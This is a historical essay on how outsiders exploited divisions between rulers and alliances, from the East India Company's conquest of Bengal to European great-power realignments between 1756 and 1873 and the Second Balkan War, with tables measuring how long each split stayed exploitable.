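The Company had already tried force while the empire was intact, between 1686 and 1690, and lost badly. *Bombay* (Hunt and Stern 2021) describes the worst part, which began when the Company started a trade war with Surat, the Mughals' great western port, and seized Mughal ships. Late in 1688 John Child, its governor at Bombay, also took grain on its way to a Mughal army. In February 1689 Sidi Yakut Khan, who commanded an allied fleet for the emperor, landed about 14,000 men and overran everything except Bombay Castle and a strip of land beside it. The garrison had numbered 400 to 500, and at least 113 of them deserted to the besiegers. The invaders left after 16 months, but only because the Company had accepted a virtually unconditional surrender. Its directors in London then said as little as they could about the defeat.

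Aurangzeb defeated the Company at Bombay using only one subordinate's forces, while his main armies were fighting the Marathas, the rising power of western India. The Company could not beat even a small part of the empire while that part stayed loyal to the emperor.

### How the empire came apart

Banerjee-Dube notes in *A History of Modern India* that the Mughal Empire was at its largest when Aurangzeb died in 1707 and collapsed within forty years. His three surviving sons fought over the throne, and two of them were dead by January 1709. The winner, Bahadur Shah, became emperor at 63, and his death in 1712 set off another war. By 1719 powerful nobles were making and removing emperors within months.

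Provincial governors stopped obeying Delhi. In 1724 the imperial prime minister, Nizam ul-Mulk, moved to Hyderabad in the south and began to rule there independently. The emperor saved face by recognising him as viceroy. In the same decade the governors of Bengal and Awadh, two rich provinces in the Ganges basin, began appointing their own officials and successors. But they did not renounce the emperor. *A Century of Political Decline* points out that every usurper was eager for recognition from Delhi, and that the Company itself minted coins in the emperor's name until 1835. This makes it hard to date when outsiders could first exploit the split. The usual choice is 1707, but 1724 may be a better date for an outsider who wanted to deal with the provinces one at a time.

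Other powers exploited the break-up long before the Company did. The Marathas conquered Gujarat, Malwa and Bundelkhand. From 1742 they raided Bengal for nearly a decade, until its nawab, or governor, agreed to pay them every year. In 1739 Nadir Shah, the ruler of Persia, defeated the emperor's army, sacked Delhi and carried off its treasure.

In 1717 the emperor Farrukhsiyar let the Company trade in Bengal duty-free for 3,000 rupees a year and gave it permission to acquire 38 villages around Calcutta, its base there. But the emperor's grants had little force in Bengal without the agreement of the nawab, Murshid Quli Khan, who stopped the Company from getting the villages.

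### Imperial decline or regional growth

Historians long treated the collapse of the Mughal government in Delhi as a collapse of India as a whole. Jadunath Sarkar blamed Aurangzeb's religious policy and his weak successors. Irfan Habib argued in 1963 that the empire had taxed the land so heavily that peasants and local landlords rebelled together.

From the 1980s, other historians studied the provinces and found considerable growth. In a 1986 study, Muzaffar Alam showed that Awadh and Punjab had quite different histories after 1707, and argued for studying the century on its own terms. C. A. Bayly argued that trade had enriched bankers, merchants and landed families, who then supported regional rulers, so the commerce that had once sustained Delhi eventually weakened it. P. J. Marshall, introducing a 2003 collection of essays on the debate, stressed how much the Company's early state resembled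 the Indian states around it.

Roy (2010), in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*, thinks this school underrates the break. By his estimates, all Indian states together, including the Company's, raised about £38 million in revenue around 1707 and only £22 million to £29 million in 1800. The Company's own revenue grew from £3 million in 1764 to £8 million in 1800, while its rivals gave away tax rights to keep their commanders fighting. According to a review in the magazine Open, Roy also finds in a later book that average real incomes in India fell between 1600 and 1750.

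These figures damage the regional school less than they appear to. The total for 1707 is the revenue the Mughal provinces were supposed to yield, and Banerjee-Dube describes a widening gap between what the empire demanded and what it collected, so part of the recorded fall may not have happened. A landlord who kept taxes that his father had sent to Delhi also reduced the treasury's income without making his district poorer. The income estimates are a stronger objection, but they cover all of India, and a province such as Bengal could have done much better.

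The debate affects the date of the opening. If the regional historians are right, Aurangzeb's death did little to help a small outsider like the Company, because the several rulers who took his place could each still crush it in their own province.

### Three explanations for the delay

The simplest explanation for the delay is that the Company at first had no army capable of conquering a province. In 1706, after several outbreaks of plague, Bombay had fewer than 40 English soldiers, many of them sick. By about 1710 it had some 1,200 soldiers of all origins, enough to defend the island. After Britain and France joined opposite sides in 1744 in the war Frederick had started over Silesia, both countries sent troops and ships to India, and their companies drilled Indian infantry, known as sepoys, in the European way. In 1746 a small French-led force routed the much larger army of an Indian governor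 near Madras, the Company's base in the south-east.

In 1740 Alivardi Khan, the deputy governor of Bihar, killed the new nawab of Bengal in battle and took his place, with the support of the Jagat Seths, the province's leading bankers. The same combination of an insecure ruler, an ambitious commander and discontented bankers brought down another nawab in 1757. The Company took no part in 1740 because it had no field army to offer.

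Still, the Company could have hired more soldiers. In August 1690, as the siege of Bombay ended, its defenders included 705 sepoy mercenaries. So the lack of an army was partly a choice, and the second explanation is that the Company wanted trade, not land.

The directors did dislike the cost of war. But Marshall, whom Roy quotes, found that mainstream British politicians condemned conquest as bad for a trading company for at least thirty years after Plassey, and the Company's men in India went on conquering anyway. Since such objections did not stop them after 1757, they can't explain much of the delay before it. The Company was not peaceful, either. After the disaster at Bombay, some of its English critics said it should trade under the protection of Asian rulers, as Indian merchants did. Hunt and Stern show that it instead chose to spend more on forts and soldiers and to tax the inhabitants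 to pay for them.

The third explanation is that the successor states were strong, and until the 1740s this was largely true of Bengal. Murshid Quli Khan put its finances in order. Alivardi survived the Maratha raids and kept the British and French from fighting each other in his province while they were at war elsewhere. Roy adds that such rulers had loyal officers and good credit with the bankers. But much of that loyalty and credit was personal to the ruler, so his heir had to earn them again.

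The first and third explanations work best together. The Company could gain territory only when it had an army within reach and a local ruler had recently died, and those conditions did not coincide until 1748.

### The Carnatic: 428 days

Nizam ul-Mulk died on 1 June 1748. His son Nasir Jung took over in Hyderabad, but a grandson, Muzaffar Jung, claimed the inheritance. Muzaffar Jung joined forces with Chanda Sahib, who wanted to become nawab of the Carnatic. This coastal region depended on Hyderabad and contained both Madras and the main French base, Pondicherry. The French governor at Pondicherry, Joseph François Dupleix, had soldiers to spare because peace was coming in Europe, and he lent the two claimants about 400 Frenchmen and some sepoys. On 3 August 1749, 428 days after the Nizam's death, the allies defeated and killed the sitting nawab, Anwaruddin, at Ambur.

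The French success drew in the British, who supported Anwaruddin's son, Muhammad Ali. Nasir Jung's vassals killed him in December 1750, and for a few weeks Dupleix had allies on both thrones. But Muzaffar Jung died in a skirmish early in 1751, and Chanda Sahib's enemies executed him in June 1752, which ended Dupleix's advantage in the Carnatic after less than three years.

The Indian claimants also tried to use the Europeans. Wibulsilp (2019), in *Nawabi Karnatak*, argues that Muhammad Ali and the Company each tried to control the other. The nawab's military schemes failed partly because he miscalculated and partly because of events he couldn't control.

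### Bengal: 440 days

Alivardi's grandson Siraj ud-Daula, who was about 23, became nawab of Bengal on 9 April 1756. An aunt and a cousin opposed him. The Company angered him by strengthening its fort at Calcutta and sheltering a rich fugitive from his court. In June he captured the city within days. Robert Clive recaptured it in January 1757 with troops that Madras had gathered to fight the French.

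Clive could have tried to overthrow Siraj then, but he made peace on 9 February. The nawab restored the Company's trading rights, partly because he feared that the Afghans who had just sacked Delhi would march east. The Company then captured the French settlement at Chandernagore in March.

Siraj's opponents at court meanwhile needed an army they could trust. The Jagat Seths, whom he had threatened and insulted, first favoured Yar Lutuf Khan, a commander on their payroll, as their candidate. They soon found a better one in Mir Jafar, who had married Alivardi's half-sister and had been the army's paymaster until Siraj recently dismissed him. Another senior officer, Rai Durlabh, also joined. The conspiracy now had bankers who feared for their fortunes, commanders who controlled much of the nawab's army, and a claimant both groups could accept.

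William Watts, the Company's representative at court, negotiated the terms. On 1 May the Company's committee in Calcutta agreed to support the coup, and in early June Mir Jafar signed a treaty promising the Company 10 million rupees, with more for Calcutta's residents. Omichund, a merchant who had carried messages between the two sides, threatened to tell Siraj about the plot unless he got a large share. Clive had two treaties drawn up, a real one without Omichund's share and a false one with it. The British admiral refused to sign the false treaty, so Clive had someone forge the admiral's signature.

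At Plassey on 23 June, Siraj had about 50,000 men and Clive about 3,000. Mir Jafar, Rai Durlabh and Yar Lutuf Khan kept their divisions out of the fighting, and Siraj fled. The Indian historian K. M. Panikkar called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Roy, who cites that remark, doubts that bankers explain the Company's rise in general, because Indian rulers relied on them just as heavily and bankers prefer to lend to whoever already looks stable. Roy's argument is fair for India as a whole, but the defections clearly decided the result at Plassey.

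If 1 May counts as the date of recognition, the Company took 387 days from Siraj's accession to see that it could divide the court, and another 53 to act. By comparison, Frederick invaded Silesia 51 days after hearing of the emperor's death. Mir Jafar's son had Siraj killed on 2 July, less than fifteen months after Siraj's accession. The Company's victory ended the split, so nobody can say how long the court would otherwise have stayed divided, but the plot was unlikely to stay secret for many months because Omichund could sell it.

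### Short openings inside a long one

The table treats the break-up of the empire as one split and the two successions as separate ones.

| | Mughal empire | Hyderabad and the Carnatic | Bengal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | English Company | French Company | English Company |
| Opening (t0) | Aurangzeb dies, 3 March 1707 | The Nizam dies, 1 June 1748 | Siraj ud-Daula's accession, 9 April 1756 |
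| First use (t2) | Plassey, 23 June 1757 | Ambur, 3 August 1749 | Plassey, 23 June 1757 |
| Delay (R + A) | 50 years 3 months | 428 days (14 months) | 440 days (14½ months) |

Plassey appears twice, once with a delay of fifty years, counted from 1707, and once with a delay of fourteen months. The shorter figure better measures how fast the Company acted, because in 1707 there was no quarrel between Siraj and Mir Jafar to exploit. The longer figure measures the period in which no single power could keep outsiders out and new openings kept appearing.

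Fourteen months is not a typical delay either, because Bengal also had changes of ruler in 1727 and 1739 and a coup in 1740, and the Company gained no territory from any of them. Listing only the successions that Europeans exploited makes the Europeans look quicker than they were.

### Buxar and the grant of Bengal's revenues

Mir Jafar couldn't pay everything he had promised, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. Mir Qasim built up his own army. Company employees were using the Company's duty-free privilege for their private trade, so he abolished the duties for everyone, which removed their advantage over Indian merchants. War followed in 1763. Mir Qasim lost and fled to Awadh, where he won over its nawab, Shuja-ud-Daula, and the emperor, Shah Alam II.

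More than six years after Plassey, the Company faced the combination of enemies it had avoided there. On 22 October 1764 its army defeated the allies at Buxar. This was much better evidence of its military strength than Plassey, because the other side fought. Superior knowledge can't have been the whole reason for the victory. Roy notes that Shuja-ud-Daula also had European commanders, and paid them 300 to 1,000 rupees a month.

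On 12 August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. Revenue didn't grow at once, and a famine in 1770 destroyed some of the early gains. But Bengal was exceptionally productive. By Roy's figures it yielded about £52 per square mile in 1795, compared with £33 in the territory of the Peshwa, the Marathas' chief minister, in 1800 and £14 in what was left of Mysore in 1799. That income let the Company borrow and keep a larger regular army. Its victory at Plassey had paid for some of its later wars, which made the remaining Indian powers more likely to combine.

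### The alliance of 1780 and how the Company divided it

By 1780 the Company had provoked the Marathas, Hyderabad and Mysore into agreeing to act together against it. The Company's government in Bombay had gone to war with the Marathas after supporting Raghunath Rao, a claimant in their succession dispute. In April 1779 Madras alarmed Nizam Ali, the ruler of Hyderabad, by making a treaty with his brother to acquire the district of Guntur. Madras had also captured Mahé, the French port through which Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, received his weapons. *Chapter XIII* of James Grant Duff's nineteenth-century *History of the Mahrattas* says that Nizam Ali devised the alliance. Hyder invaded the Carnatic in July 1780 with the strongest army the British had yet faced in India, and in September he destroyed a Company detachment.

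Warren Hastings, the governor-general in Calcutta, dealt with the allies one at a time. He and his council had already cancelled the Guntur treaty in February, which did much to calm Nizam Ali. This was selective accommodation, or offering concessions to one adversary to detach it from another.

The eastern Marathas were reluctant enemies. Their ruler, Mudhoji Bhonsle, sent 30,000 horsemen towards Bengal to satisfy his allies, but they took seven months on the march to show Hastings that Mudhoji meant no harm. Hastings had secretly promised him 1.6 million rupees and paid 300,000 of it. In 1781 Hastings agreed to pay the rest and to help raise a loan of another million, and the army went home. Grant Duff believed it could have pillaged Bengal.

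Hastings first used force against Mahadji Sindhia, one of the strongest Maratha commanders, and then made concessions to him. Company troops invaded Sindhia's lands and routed his army in its camp on the night of 24 March 1781. On 13 October Sindhia made a separate peace, under which he recovered his territory west of the river Jumna and promised to mediate. This led to the Treaty of Salbai, signed on 17 May 1782, about 22 months after Hyder's invasion. In return for peace, the Company handed back all the territory it had conquered from the Marathas since their treaty of 1776.

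Nana Fadnavis, the minister who ran the Maratha government at Poona, then delayed ratifying the treaty for seven months. According to *Chapter XIV* of the same history, he told the British that he stood by Hyder, hoping they would give up the island of Salsette to win him over. He told Hyder's envoys that he would ratify it unless Hyder returned Maratha land. Hyder died on 7 December, and Nana ratified the treaty thirteen days later. Hyder's son Tipu fought on without the Marathas until March 1784, and did well enough that Hastings considered the peace humiliating.

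Grant Duff is a biased source. He wrote that "Indian chicane is no match for European honesty" in the same chapter where he described how Hastings bought off an army. But he also used the Maratha leaders' letters, and his account of their aims makes it easy to see why the alliance collapsed. Nana wanted back the land that Hyder had taken, and Nizam Ali hated Hyder as an upstart. In June 1784, three months after Tipu made peace, Nana and Nizam Ali met near the river Krishna to plan a war against Mysore.

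## Changes of side among European great powers, 1756-1873

European governments changed sides about as readily as the Marathas and Hyderabad did in the 1780s. From the 1750s, Britain, France, Austria, Russia and Prussia were Europe's five great powers, meaning states strong enough to matter in any general war. None could safely fight all the others, so each needed partners, and a partner could leave for a better offer.

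With only five powers, a single change of side can turn a majority of three into a minority of two. The power that has lost a partner must find another, often by winning over another power's ally, which breaks a second partnership. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister who profited most from such moves, told a Russian diplomat in 1880 that in a world of five powers the aim was to be one of three. The eighteenth-century alliances were nicknamed after the quadrille, a dance with constant changes of partner, and Watson (2021) describes them as mostly matters of convenience and momentary interest.

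### The reversal of alliances in 1756

In March 1749 Maria Theresa gave her ministers fourteen days to say which alliances Austria should rely on, now that Frederick II of Prussia held Silesia. Wenzel Anton von Kaunitz, who had negotiated the peace of 1748 for Austria, gave his answer in *Count Kaunitz’s Views on Austrian Foreign Policy (March 24, 1749)*. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Count Wenzel Anton von Kaunitz (1711-1794)*, secret talks between Britain and France had undermined him during the peace negotiations and convinced him that Britain was unreliable.

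Kaunitz argued that Austria had to recover Silesia, because from there Frederick could march into the heart of the Habsburg lands whenever trouble broke out elsewhere. But Austria could not count on beating Prussia alone, even if every other power stayed neutral. Britain would not help, since Frederick had a strong following there. Russia offered the best hope, but its help was not enough and was "subject to the risk of change". That left France, the Habsburgs' enemy for some two and a half centuries. France profited from a strong Prussia, so Austria would have to offer it something worth more, which Kaunitz admitted looked almost impossible.

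For nearly seven years, Austria could not win France away from its ally Prussia. Kaunitz tried as ambassador in Paris from 1750 to 1753, and then took charge of Austrian foreign policy. Austria made a new offer in the late summer of 1755 and secret talks began, but the French were still unwilling to drop Prussia.

Frederick solved the problem for him. Britain and France were already fighting in North America, and George II feared for Hanover, the German state he also ruled. In September 1755 Britain agreed to pay for a Russian army within reach of Prussia. This alarmed Frederick, and on 16 January 1756 he signed the Convention of Westminster with Britain, in which both promised to keep foreign armies out of Germany. He expected the French to be annoyed but to stay with him, because they could hardly turn to Austria. Hostility between France and the Habsburgs had been taken for granted since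 the beginning of modern European history (Horn, 2008, *The Diplomatic Revolution*).

In early February the French king's council decided not to renew its expiring treaty with Prussia, and on 1 May France and Austria signed a defensive alliance at Versailles. Empress Elizabeth of Russia was furious that the British had come to terms with Frederick of Prussia while paying her to threaten him, and she offered Austria an attack on Prussia. Frederick struck first, invading Saxony on 29 August. In May 1757 France promised to help Austria recover Silesia in return for territory in the Austrian Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium.

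The treaty at Versailles came only 106 days after Frederick's convention with Britain. The negotiations took longer, since Austria and France had already been talking secretly for more than four months when Frederick signed. Still, Austria's years of preparation did not reduce the time it had to exploit the split between France and Prussia, because the split had not yet happened. When it did, Kaunitz had already made France a proposal and had an envoy in Paris to press it. He had not foreseen how the split would come about, and he might have waited many more years without Frederick's miscalculation.

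Austria then had France as a partner against Prussia until France left the war on 10 February 1763. Austria failed to recover Silesia in almost seven years of fighting.

### Russia's exit from the war in 1762

By the end of 1761 Frederick was close to defeat. Russian troops had held East Prussia for almost four years and had just taken the Baltic port of Kolberg, while the Austrians had captured Schweidnitz, one of the main fortresses in Silesia. On 6 January 1762, the day after Elizabeth of Russia died, he wrote to his foreign minister about negotiating to save what fragments of his territory he could for his nephew.

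News of Elizabeth's death reached Frederick about two weeks later. Her heir, Peter III, had been born a German duke and idolised Frederick, who sent an envoy with congratulations and let Peter take the initiative. On 5 May, 120 days after Elizabeth's death, Russia and Prussia signed a peace that returned everything Russia had conquered, without payment. Sweden, which had been fighting Prussia in the north, made peace on 22 May. In June Peter signed an alliance with Prussia, and a Russian corps of about 20,000 men under General Chernyshev joined Frederick in Silesia.

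Peter's officers did not share his admiration for Prussia. On 9 July his wife Catherine overthrew him with the help of the guards, 185 days after he took the throne. She kept the peace with Prussia but ordered Chernyshev home. When the order arrived on 18 July, Frederick was preparing to attack the Austrians at Burkersdorf, and he persuaded Chernyshev to stay in camp for three more days without fighting. The Austrians, who did not know about the order, kept troops facing the Russians. Frederick won the battle on 21 July and recaptured Schweidnitz in October.

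The peace returned East Prussia to Frederick, the end of the fighting in the north and east freed soldiers for Silesia, and Chernyshev's corps gave him a temporary advantage there. Only the corps depended on Peter staying in power. The opening lasted six months if it ended when Russia stopped helping Prussia, but it outlasted the war if it ended only when Russia rejoined Austria. The six-month figure is more cautious, because in July nobody in Berlin could be sure that Catherine would keep the peace.

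Russia's exit may have been only one of the reasons Prussia survived, although it is popularly seen as the only one. Austria was so short of money that it was already cutting its army that winter. But Frederick probably could not have retaken Schweidnitz while he was still fighting the Russians.

### France and the separate peaces, 1795-1807

Between 1792 and 1814 France fought a series of coalitions, and most of them broke up when a member made peace on its own. Each peace let France concentrate on the remaining members.

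Prussia left the first coalition at Basel on 5 April 1795 and took most of northern Germany into neutrality with it. French armies crossed the Rhine against Austria that September, but the Austrians had driven them back by the end of the year. The next spring Napoleon Bonaparte attacked the Austrians in Italy with much more success. Prussia stayed neutral for eleven and a half years. In November 1805 it promised to join Austria and Russia unless Napoleon accepted its terms, but he won at Austerlitz on 2 December, before the Prussian envoy had delivered them.

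Austria made peace at Campo Formio on 17 October 1797, which left Britain fighting almost alone. Napoleon considered invading England, decided it was hopeless, and sailed for Egypt on 19 May 1798. The expedition made poor use of Austria's absence from the war, because the British destroyed his fleet in August and one of France's best armies was stranded across the Mediterranean when Austria returned to the war in March 1799.

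After Austerlitz, Austria made peace again at Pressburg on 26 December 1805. This time Napoleon used Austria's absence from the war to reorganise Germany. In July 1806 he gathered sixteen German states into the Confederation of the Rhine, under his protection, and in October he crushed Prussia at Jena. Russia made peace at Tilsit on 7 July 1807 and agreed to join his blockade of British trade. By 18 October a French army was crossing Spain to close Portugal's ports.

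Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, argues that these powers left the coalitions because France had beaten them, and that few chose to side with the stronger power for gain. By his count, five of the seven states that France threatened fought before they came to terms. His argument explains the treaties of Pressburg and Tilsit well but the treaty of Basel poorly. His table has Prussia leaving in 1793 after losses in the Rhineland, but Prussia signed only in 1795, when it was short of money and wanted its army for the final partition of Poland. Russia's departure from the second coalition in 1800 doesn't fit either, as Whiteneck concedes, because it owed much to Tsar Paul's violent temper.

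Whiteneck uses a simple game to explain when a defeated power rejoined the fight against France. A continental state can join a coalition or stay out, while France can threaten it or reward it. France always does better by threatening. The threatened state does better to stay out if it lacks active British help, but to join if Britain sends money and troops. Whiteneck chose the payoffs to match the history, so the game illustrates his argument but can't test it. The idea still helps in measuring how long a split stayed exploitable, because it predicts that a separate peace will last until the loser has rebuilt its army and Britain is seriously engaged on land. Austria did return to war in April 1809, when British troops were fighting in Portugal and Spain and Britain was offering subsidies.

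### How the treaty of Chaumont barred a separate peace

Early in 1814 the allies were in France, but Napoleon won several quick victories in February and wrote to the Austrian emperor, his father-in-law, hoping to detach him from the alliance. The allies responded with the treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March. Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia promised not to negotiate separately with France and to sign no peace, truce or convention except by common consent. Each also promised to keep 150,000 men in the field. Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, printed the text that May.

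Britain also promised £5 million for 1814, which the other three would share equally and receive in monthly instalments, so a government that deserted could expect to lose income. If peace came early, Austria and Prussia would get two extra months' money and Russia four, to cover the cost of marching home. The treaty also created a twenty-year defensive alliance against France, in which each ally would provide 60,000 men to help any member that France attacked.

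The promise alone would not have kept the allies together. In April 1807 Russia and Prussia had made much the same promise to each other at Bartenstein, but Russia signed its own peace at Tilsit 72 days later, after losing the battle of Friedland. The allies of 1814 were winning, and Napoleon abdicated 36 days after the date on the treaty, so they had little time or reason to break the promise. Within months of his abdication, they began to quarrel over Poland and Saxony.

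### Thirty-nine years with few openings

Exploitable splits among five great powers are more common in some periods than in others. No great power fought another from 1815 to 1854. The historian Paul Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, attributes this peace to the rules and treaties made at Vienna in 1814 and 1815, under which the powers settled disputes at conferences. When one of them needed restraining, the others jointly pressed it to respect the treaties, a method he calls grouping.

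France was isolated in 1840, when the other four great powers agreed to rescue the Ottoman sultan from his rebellious governor in Egypt, whom France favoured. France prepared for war, largely as a bluff. A third party would have had little time to exploit the split, because Austria and Prussia helped France back down with its honour intact, and within a year all five powers had signed a new agreement on the Turkish straits.

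### Austria and Russia, 1854-1873

Russia had sent an army to save Austria from the Hungarian revolution in 1849. Five years later, Russia was at war with the Ottoman Empire, Britain and France, and Austria sided against it. On 3 June 1854 Austria demanded that Russian troops leave the Danubian principalities, in what is now Romania. They withdrew in August, and according to *Europe post 1848* (2015), this ended an alliance formed in the wars against Napoleon. In December 1855 Austria threatened to enter the war unless Russia accepted the allies' terms. Russia accepted, but Britain and France felt little gratitude to Austria because it had never fought. EBSCO traces the later unification of Italy and Germany to Austria's resulting isolation.

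Trager (2012), in *Long-Term Consequences of Aggressive Diplomacy*, compares nearly identical situations before and after these ultimatums to study their effect. Germany provides one such comparison. In 1850, when Austria and Prussia nearly went to war over who should lead the German states, Russia backed Austria and Prussia gave way. When Austria and Prussia went to war over the same question in 1866, Russia stayed neutral.

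Napoleon III of France and Count Cavour, the prime minister of Piedmont, were the first to use the estrangement. According to Macmillan's *The Crimean War, 1853–1856*, breaking the Austro-Russian alliance had been one of Napoleon's war aims. Piedmont wanted to drive the Austrians out of northern Italy, whose borders Austria, Russia and Prussia had guaranteed as a bloc. The Crimean peace left Austria to defend those borders alone, and MuseoTorino dates the change in Cavour's thinking to that spring, in 1856. He and Napoleon III agreed on a war at Plombières in July 1858, and in March 1859 Russia secretly promised France its goodwill. Austria invaded Piedmont on 29 April. The French and Piedmontese won at Solferino on 24 June, but less than three weeks later Napoleon III made an armistice without telling his ally. Weapons and Warfare attributes this to fear that the German states would fight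 for Austria. The war gave Piedmont most of Lombardy but not Venetia, which Cavour had also expected.

Bismarck saw the same opportunity at about the same time. In April 1856, as Prussia's envoy to the German Confederation, he wrote that Prussia would soon have to fight Austria for its existence. He had no power to act on this until he became prime minister in September 1862. In February 1863 he offered Russia help against a Polish revolt, which required little of Prussia and pleased the tsar. In April 1866 he signed an alliance with Italy that obliged Italy to fight only if war came within three months. Prussian troops marched 69 days later, on 16 June, and beat the Austrians decisively at Königgrätz on 3 July.

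The estrangement helped Bismarck again in 1870. Many in Vienna wanted revenge for Königgrätz, and France hoped for Austrian help against Prussia. But Russia had signalled that it would move troops to the Austrian frontier if Austria entered the war, and Austria stayed neutral. Russia took its reward that autumn by renouncing the clauses of the 1856 peace that barred its warships from the Black Sea.

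After France's defeat, Austria gave up hope of regaining its place in Germany and sought allies. On 6 June 1873 Alexander II and Franz Joseph agreed at Schönbrunn to consult each other when disputes arose, and the German emperor joined them in October, forming the Three Emperors' League. Austria and Russia remained rivals in the Balkans, but an outsider could no longer assume that either would welcome the other's defeat.

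### Whether the powers moved to keep a balance

If states reliably worked to keep a balance of power, a third party could predict that the strongest power's partners would leave it. Schroeder (1975) set out this theory in *The "Balance of Power" System*, but he came to doubt that states followed it after surveying three centuries and concluding that threatened states often hid from the danger or joined the stronger side.

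The political scientists Colin and Miriam Elman debate Schroeder in *History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995). They accept his evidence that states in the aggregate do not balance, but object that he has refuted only one version of neo-realism. Neo-realists explain what states do mainly by the dangers of a world with no government above them, and the Elmans argue that a weak state hiding from Napoleon was still responding sensibly to an outside threat.

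The moves from 1756 to 1873 mostly support Schroeder. In 1756 Austria, France and Russia lined up against Prussia, which had the smallest population of the five great powers, and Kaunitz cared more about recovering Silesia than about equilibrium. No other great power helped France in 1870, though Prussia's victory made it the strongest power on the continent. The clearest case of balancing is the 1814 Treaty of Chaumont, whose preamble calls for "a just balance of power", but by then Napoleon had already lost one army in Russia and another in Germany.

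The Elmans' broader theory fits these cases better, but it treats joining a coalition, hiding from a threat and siding with the threatening power as all sensible responses, so a third party can't use it to predict when a rival's partner will leave. It also doesn't easily explain why Russia reversed its policy in 1762, since Prussia was no more or less dangerous to Russia the day after Elizabeth died. Whiteneck argues that states did balance against France throughout 1792 to 1815 and paused only when France had beaten them. Even if he is right, the pauses lasted years, and Napoleon conquered much of Europe during them.

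### What lengthened and shortened the windows

In the table, Napoleonic France recognises each separate peace on the day France signs it, and the window closes when the power that made peace goes back to war with France. The estrangement of Austria and Russia appears twice because two sets of outsiders used it.

| Split (third party) | Opening (t0) | Recognition (t1) | First use (t2) | Closing (t3) | Delay (R + A) | Window (W) |
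|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Prussia (Austria) | 16 January 1756 | Early February 1756 | 1 May 1756 | 10 February 1763 | 106 days | 7 years 1 month |
| Russia and Austria (Prussia) | 5 January 1762 | About 19 January 1762 | 5 May 1762 | 9 July 1762 | 120 days | 185 days |
| Prussia leaves at Basel (France) | 5 April 1795 | Same day | Rhine crossing, September 1795 | October 1806 | 5 months | 11 years 6 months |
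| Austria leaves at Campo Formio (France) | 17 October 1797 | Same day | Egypt, 19 May 1798 | March 1799 | 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Austria leaves at Pressburg (France) | 26 December 1805 | Same day | Confederation of the Rhine, 12 July 1806 | April 1809 | 6½ months | 3 years 3 months |
| Russia leaves at Tilsit (France) | 7 July 1807 | Same day | March on Portugal, 18 October 1807 | June 1812 | 103 days | Almost 5 years |
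| Austria and Russia (France and Piedmont) | 3 June 1854 | Spring 1856 | 29 April 1859 | 6 June 1873 | 4 years 11 months | 19 years |
| Austria and Russia (Prussia) | 3 June 1854 | September 1862, Bismarck takes office | 16 June 1866 | 6 June 1873 | 12 years | 19 years |

The delays were short when a treaty or a death made the split known and the third party was already at war or in negotiations. Frederick had an army in the field in 1762, and Kaunitz had an envoy in Paris in 1756. The delays were longer after the Crimean War because nobody was ready. Piedmont was too small to fight Austria alone and needed two years to win over Napoleon III, while Prussia had to wait for a minister who wanted to fight.

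The time these splits stayed exploitable varies much more, from six months to nineteen years. The shortest split depended on Tsar Peter III's admiration for Frederick the Great and ended when Peter was overthrown. The splits Napoleon created by winning battles lasted longer, but Austria was always likely to fight again because it lost territory in each peace and wanted it back. It returned to war after seventeen months the first time and after more than three years the second, following a heavier defeat and a thorough reform of its army.

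Austria and Russia stayed apart for much longer, because Russia had a grievance that only a new settlement could remove. It wanted its fleet back on the Black Sea, and Austria had helped to impose the peace that forbade it. The quarrel lost much of its force once Russia regained that right in 1871. Bismarck had gained more from the quarrel than anyone, but he now helped to end it, because he no longer needed Russia to hold Austria back and had to keep both of them from allying with France.

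## How soon victorious coalitions fell apart

The treaty of Chaumont bound Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia together against Napoleon. Ten months later, with Napoleon in exile, Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with France against Russia and Prussia.

Winning a war removes a coalition's main reason for staying together. While the enemy is fighting, each partner needs the others' armies. Once the enemy is beaten, the most dangerous army within reach may well belong to an ally, and no government can promise how its successors will behave. The victors also have to divide the spoils. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that an insecure state asks who will gain more, because a partner that takes two-thirds may later use its share against the one that took a third. Davis sets out this theory in *Victims of Success?* in order to attack it. He also quotes William Riker's version,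 in which the winners of a total victory can take only from each other.

Partners can foresee this and still join forces, because each may prefer fighting the other later to facing the common enemy alone.

### The Balkan League and its two neighbours

In October 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire, and within weeks they had taken almost all its land in Europe. They made peace in London on 30 May 1913. Thirty days later, on the night of 29 June, Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece.

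The Balkan allies were quarrelling over Macedonia. Bulgaria and Serbia had agreed in March 1912 how to divide it, with the tsar of Russia as arbitrator, on the assumption that Serbia would also get a coast on the Adriatic. But Austria-Hungary and Italy insisted on an independent Albania there, and Serbia wanted compensation in the part of Macedonia that its army was holding. Bulgaria had meanwhile conquered Thrace, which both countries had expected the Ottomans to keep. In *The Balkan Wars*, Schurman (1914) describes a map he obtained in Belgrade in June 1913, when he was the American minister in Athens. It showed that Bulgaria's claims would give it more than twice as much conquered land as Serbia. Greece and Bulgaria had no agreement about territory. According to 1914-1918-online's *War in the Balkans*, the Bulgarians thought so little of the Greek army that they hadn't seen the need for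 an agreement.

The allies began to split before the peace treaty. They had been skirmishing in Macedonia for months, and Serbia formally demanded a new division on 28 May. Greece and Serbia also allied against Bulgaria, on 5 May according to 1914-1918-online or 1 June according to Schurman. The peace treaty let Bulgaria move most of its army from the Ottoman front to Macedonia, so the thirty days were partly the time needed to move the troops.

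Bulgaria's prime minister, Stoyan Daneff, decided against war on 28 June, but that evening General Savoff ordered an attack on Bulgaria's former allies, Serbia and Greece, without telling him. One of Savoff's stated aims was to make them more conciliatory. Senior officers had told Schurman they would be in Belgrade within eight days, but the Serbs and Greeks drove the Bulgarians back to roughly the old frontier.

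While the whole Bulgarian army was busy in the south-west, Romania invaded from the north on 10 July and the Ottomans from the south-east two days later. Neither met any real resistance. The Ottomans retook Adrianople, the main city of Thrace, on 22 July, 53 days after signing it away. Tağmat's *Bulgarian Occupation in Edirne According to International Carnigie Report* gives the same date for the end of the Bulgarian occupation. Romania gained southern Dobruja, a fertile region with about 300,000 people.

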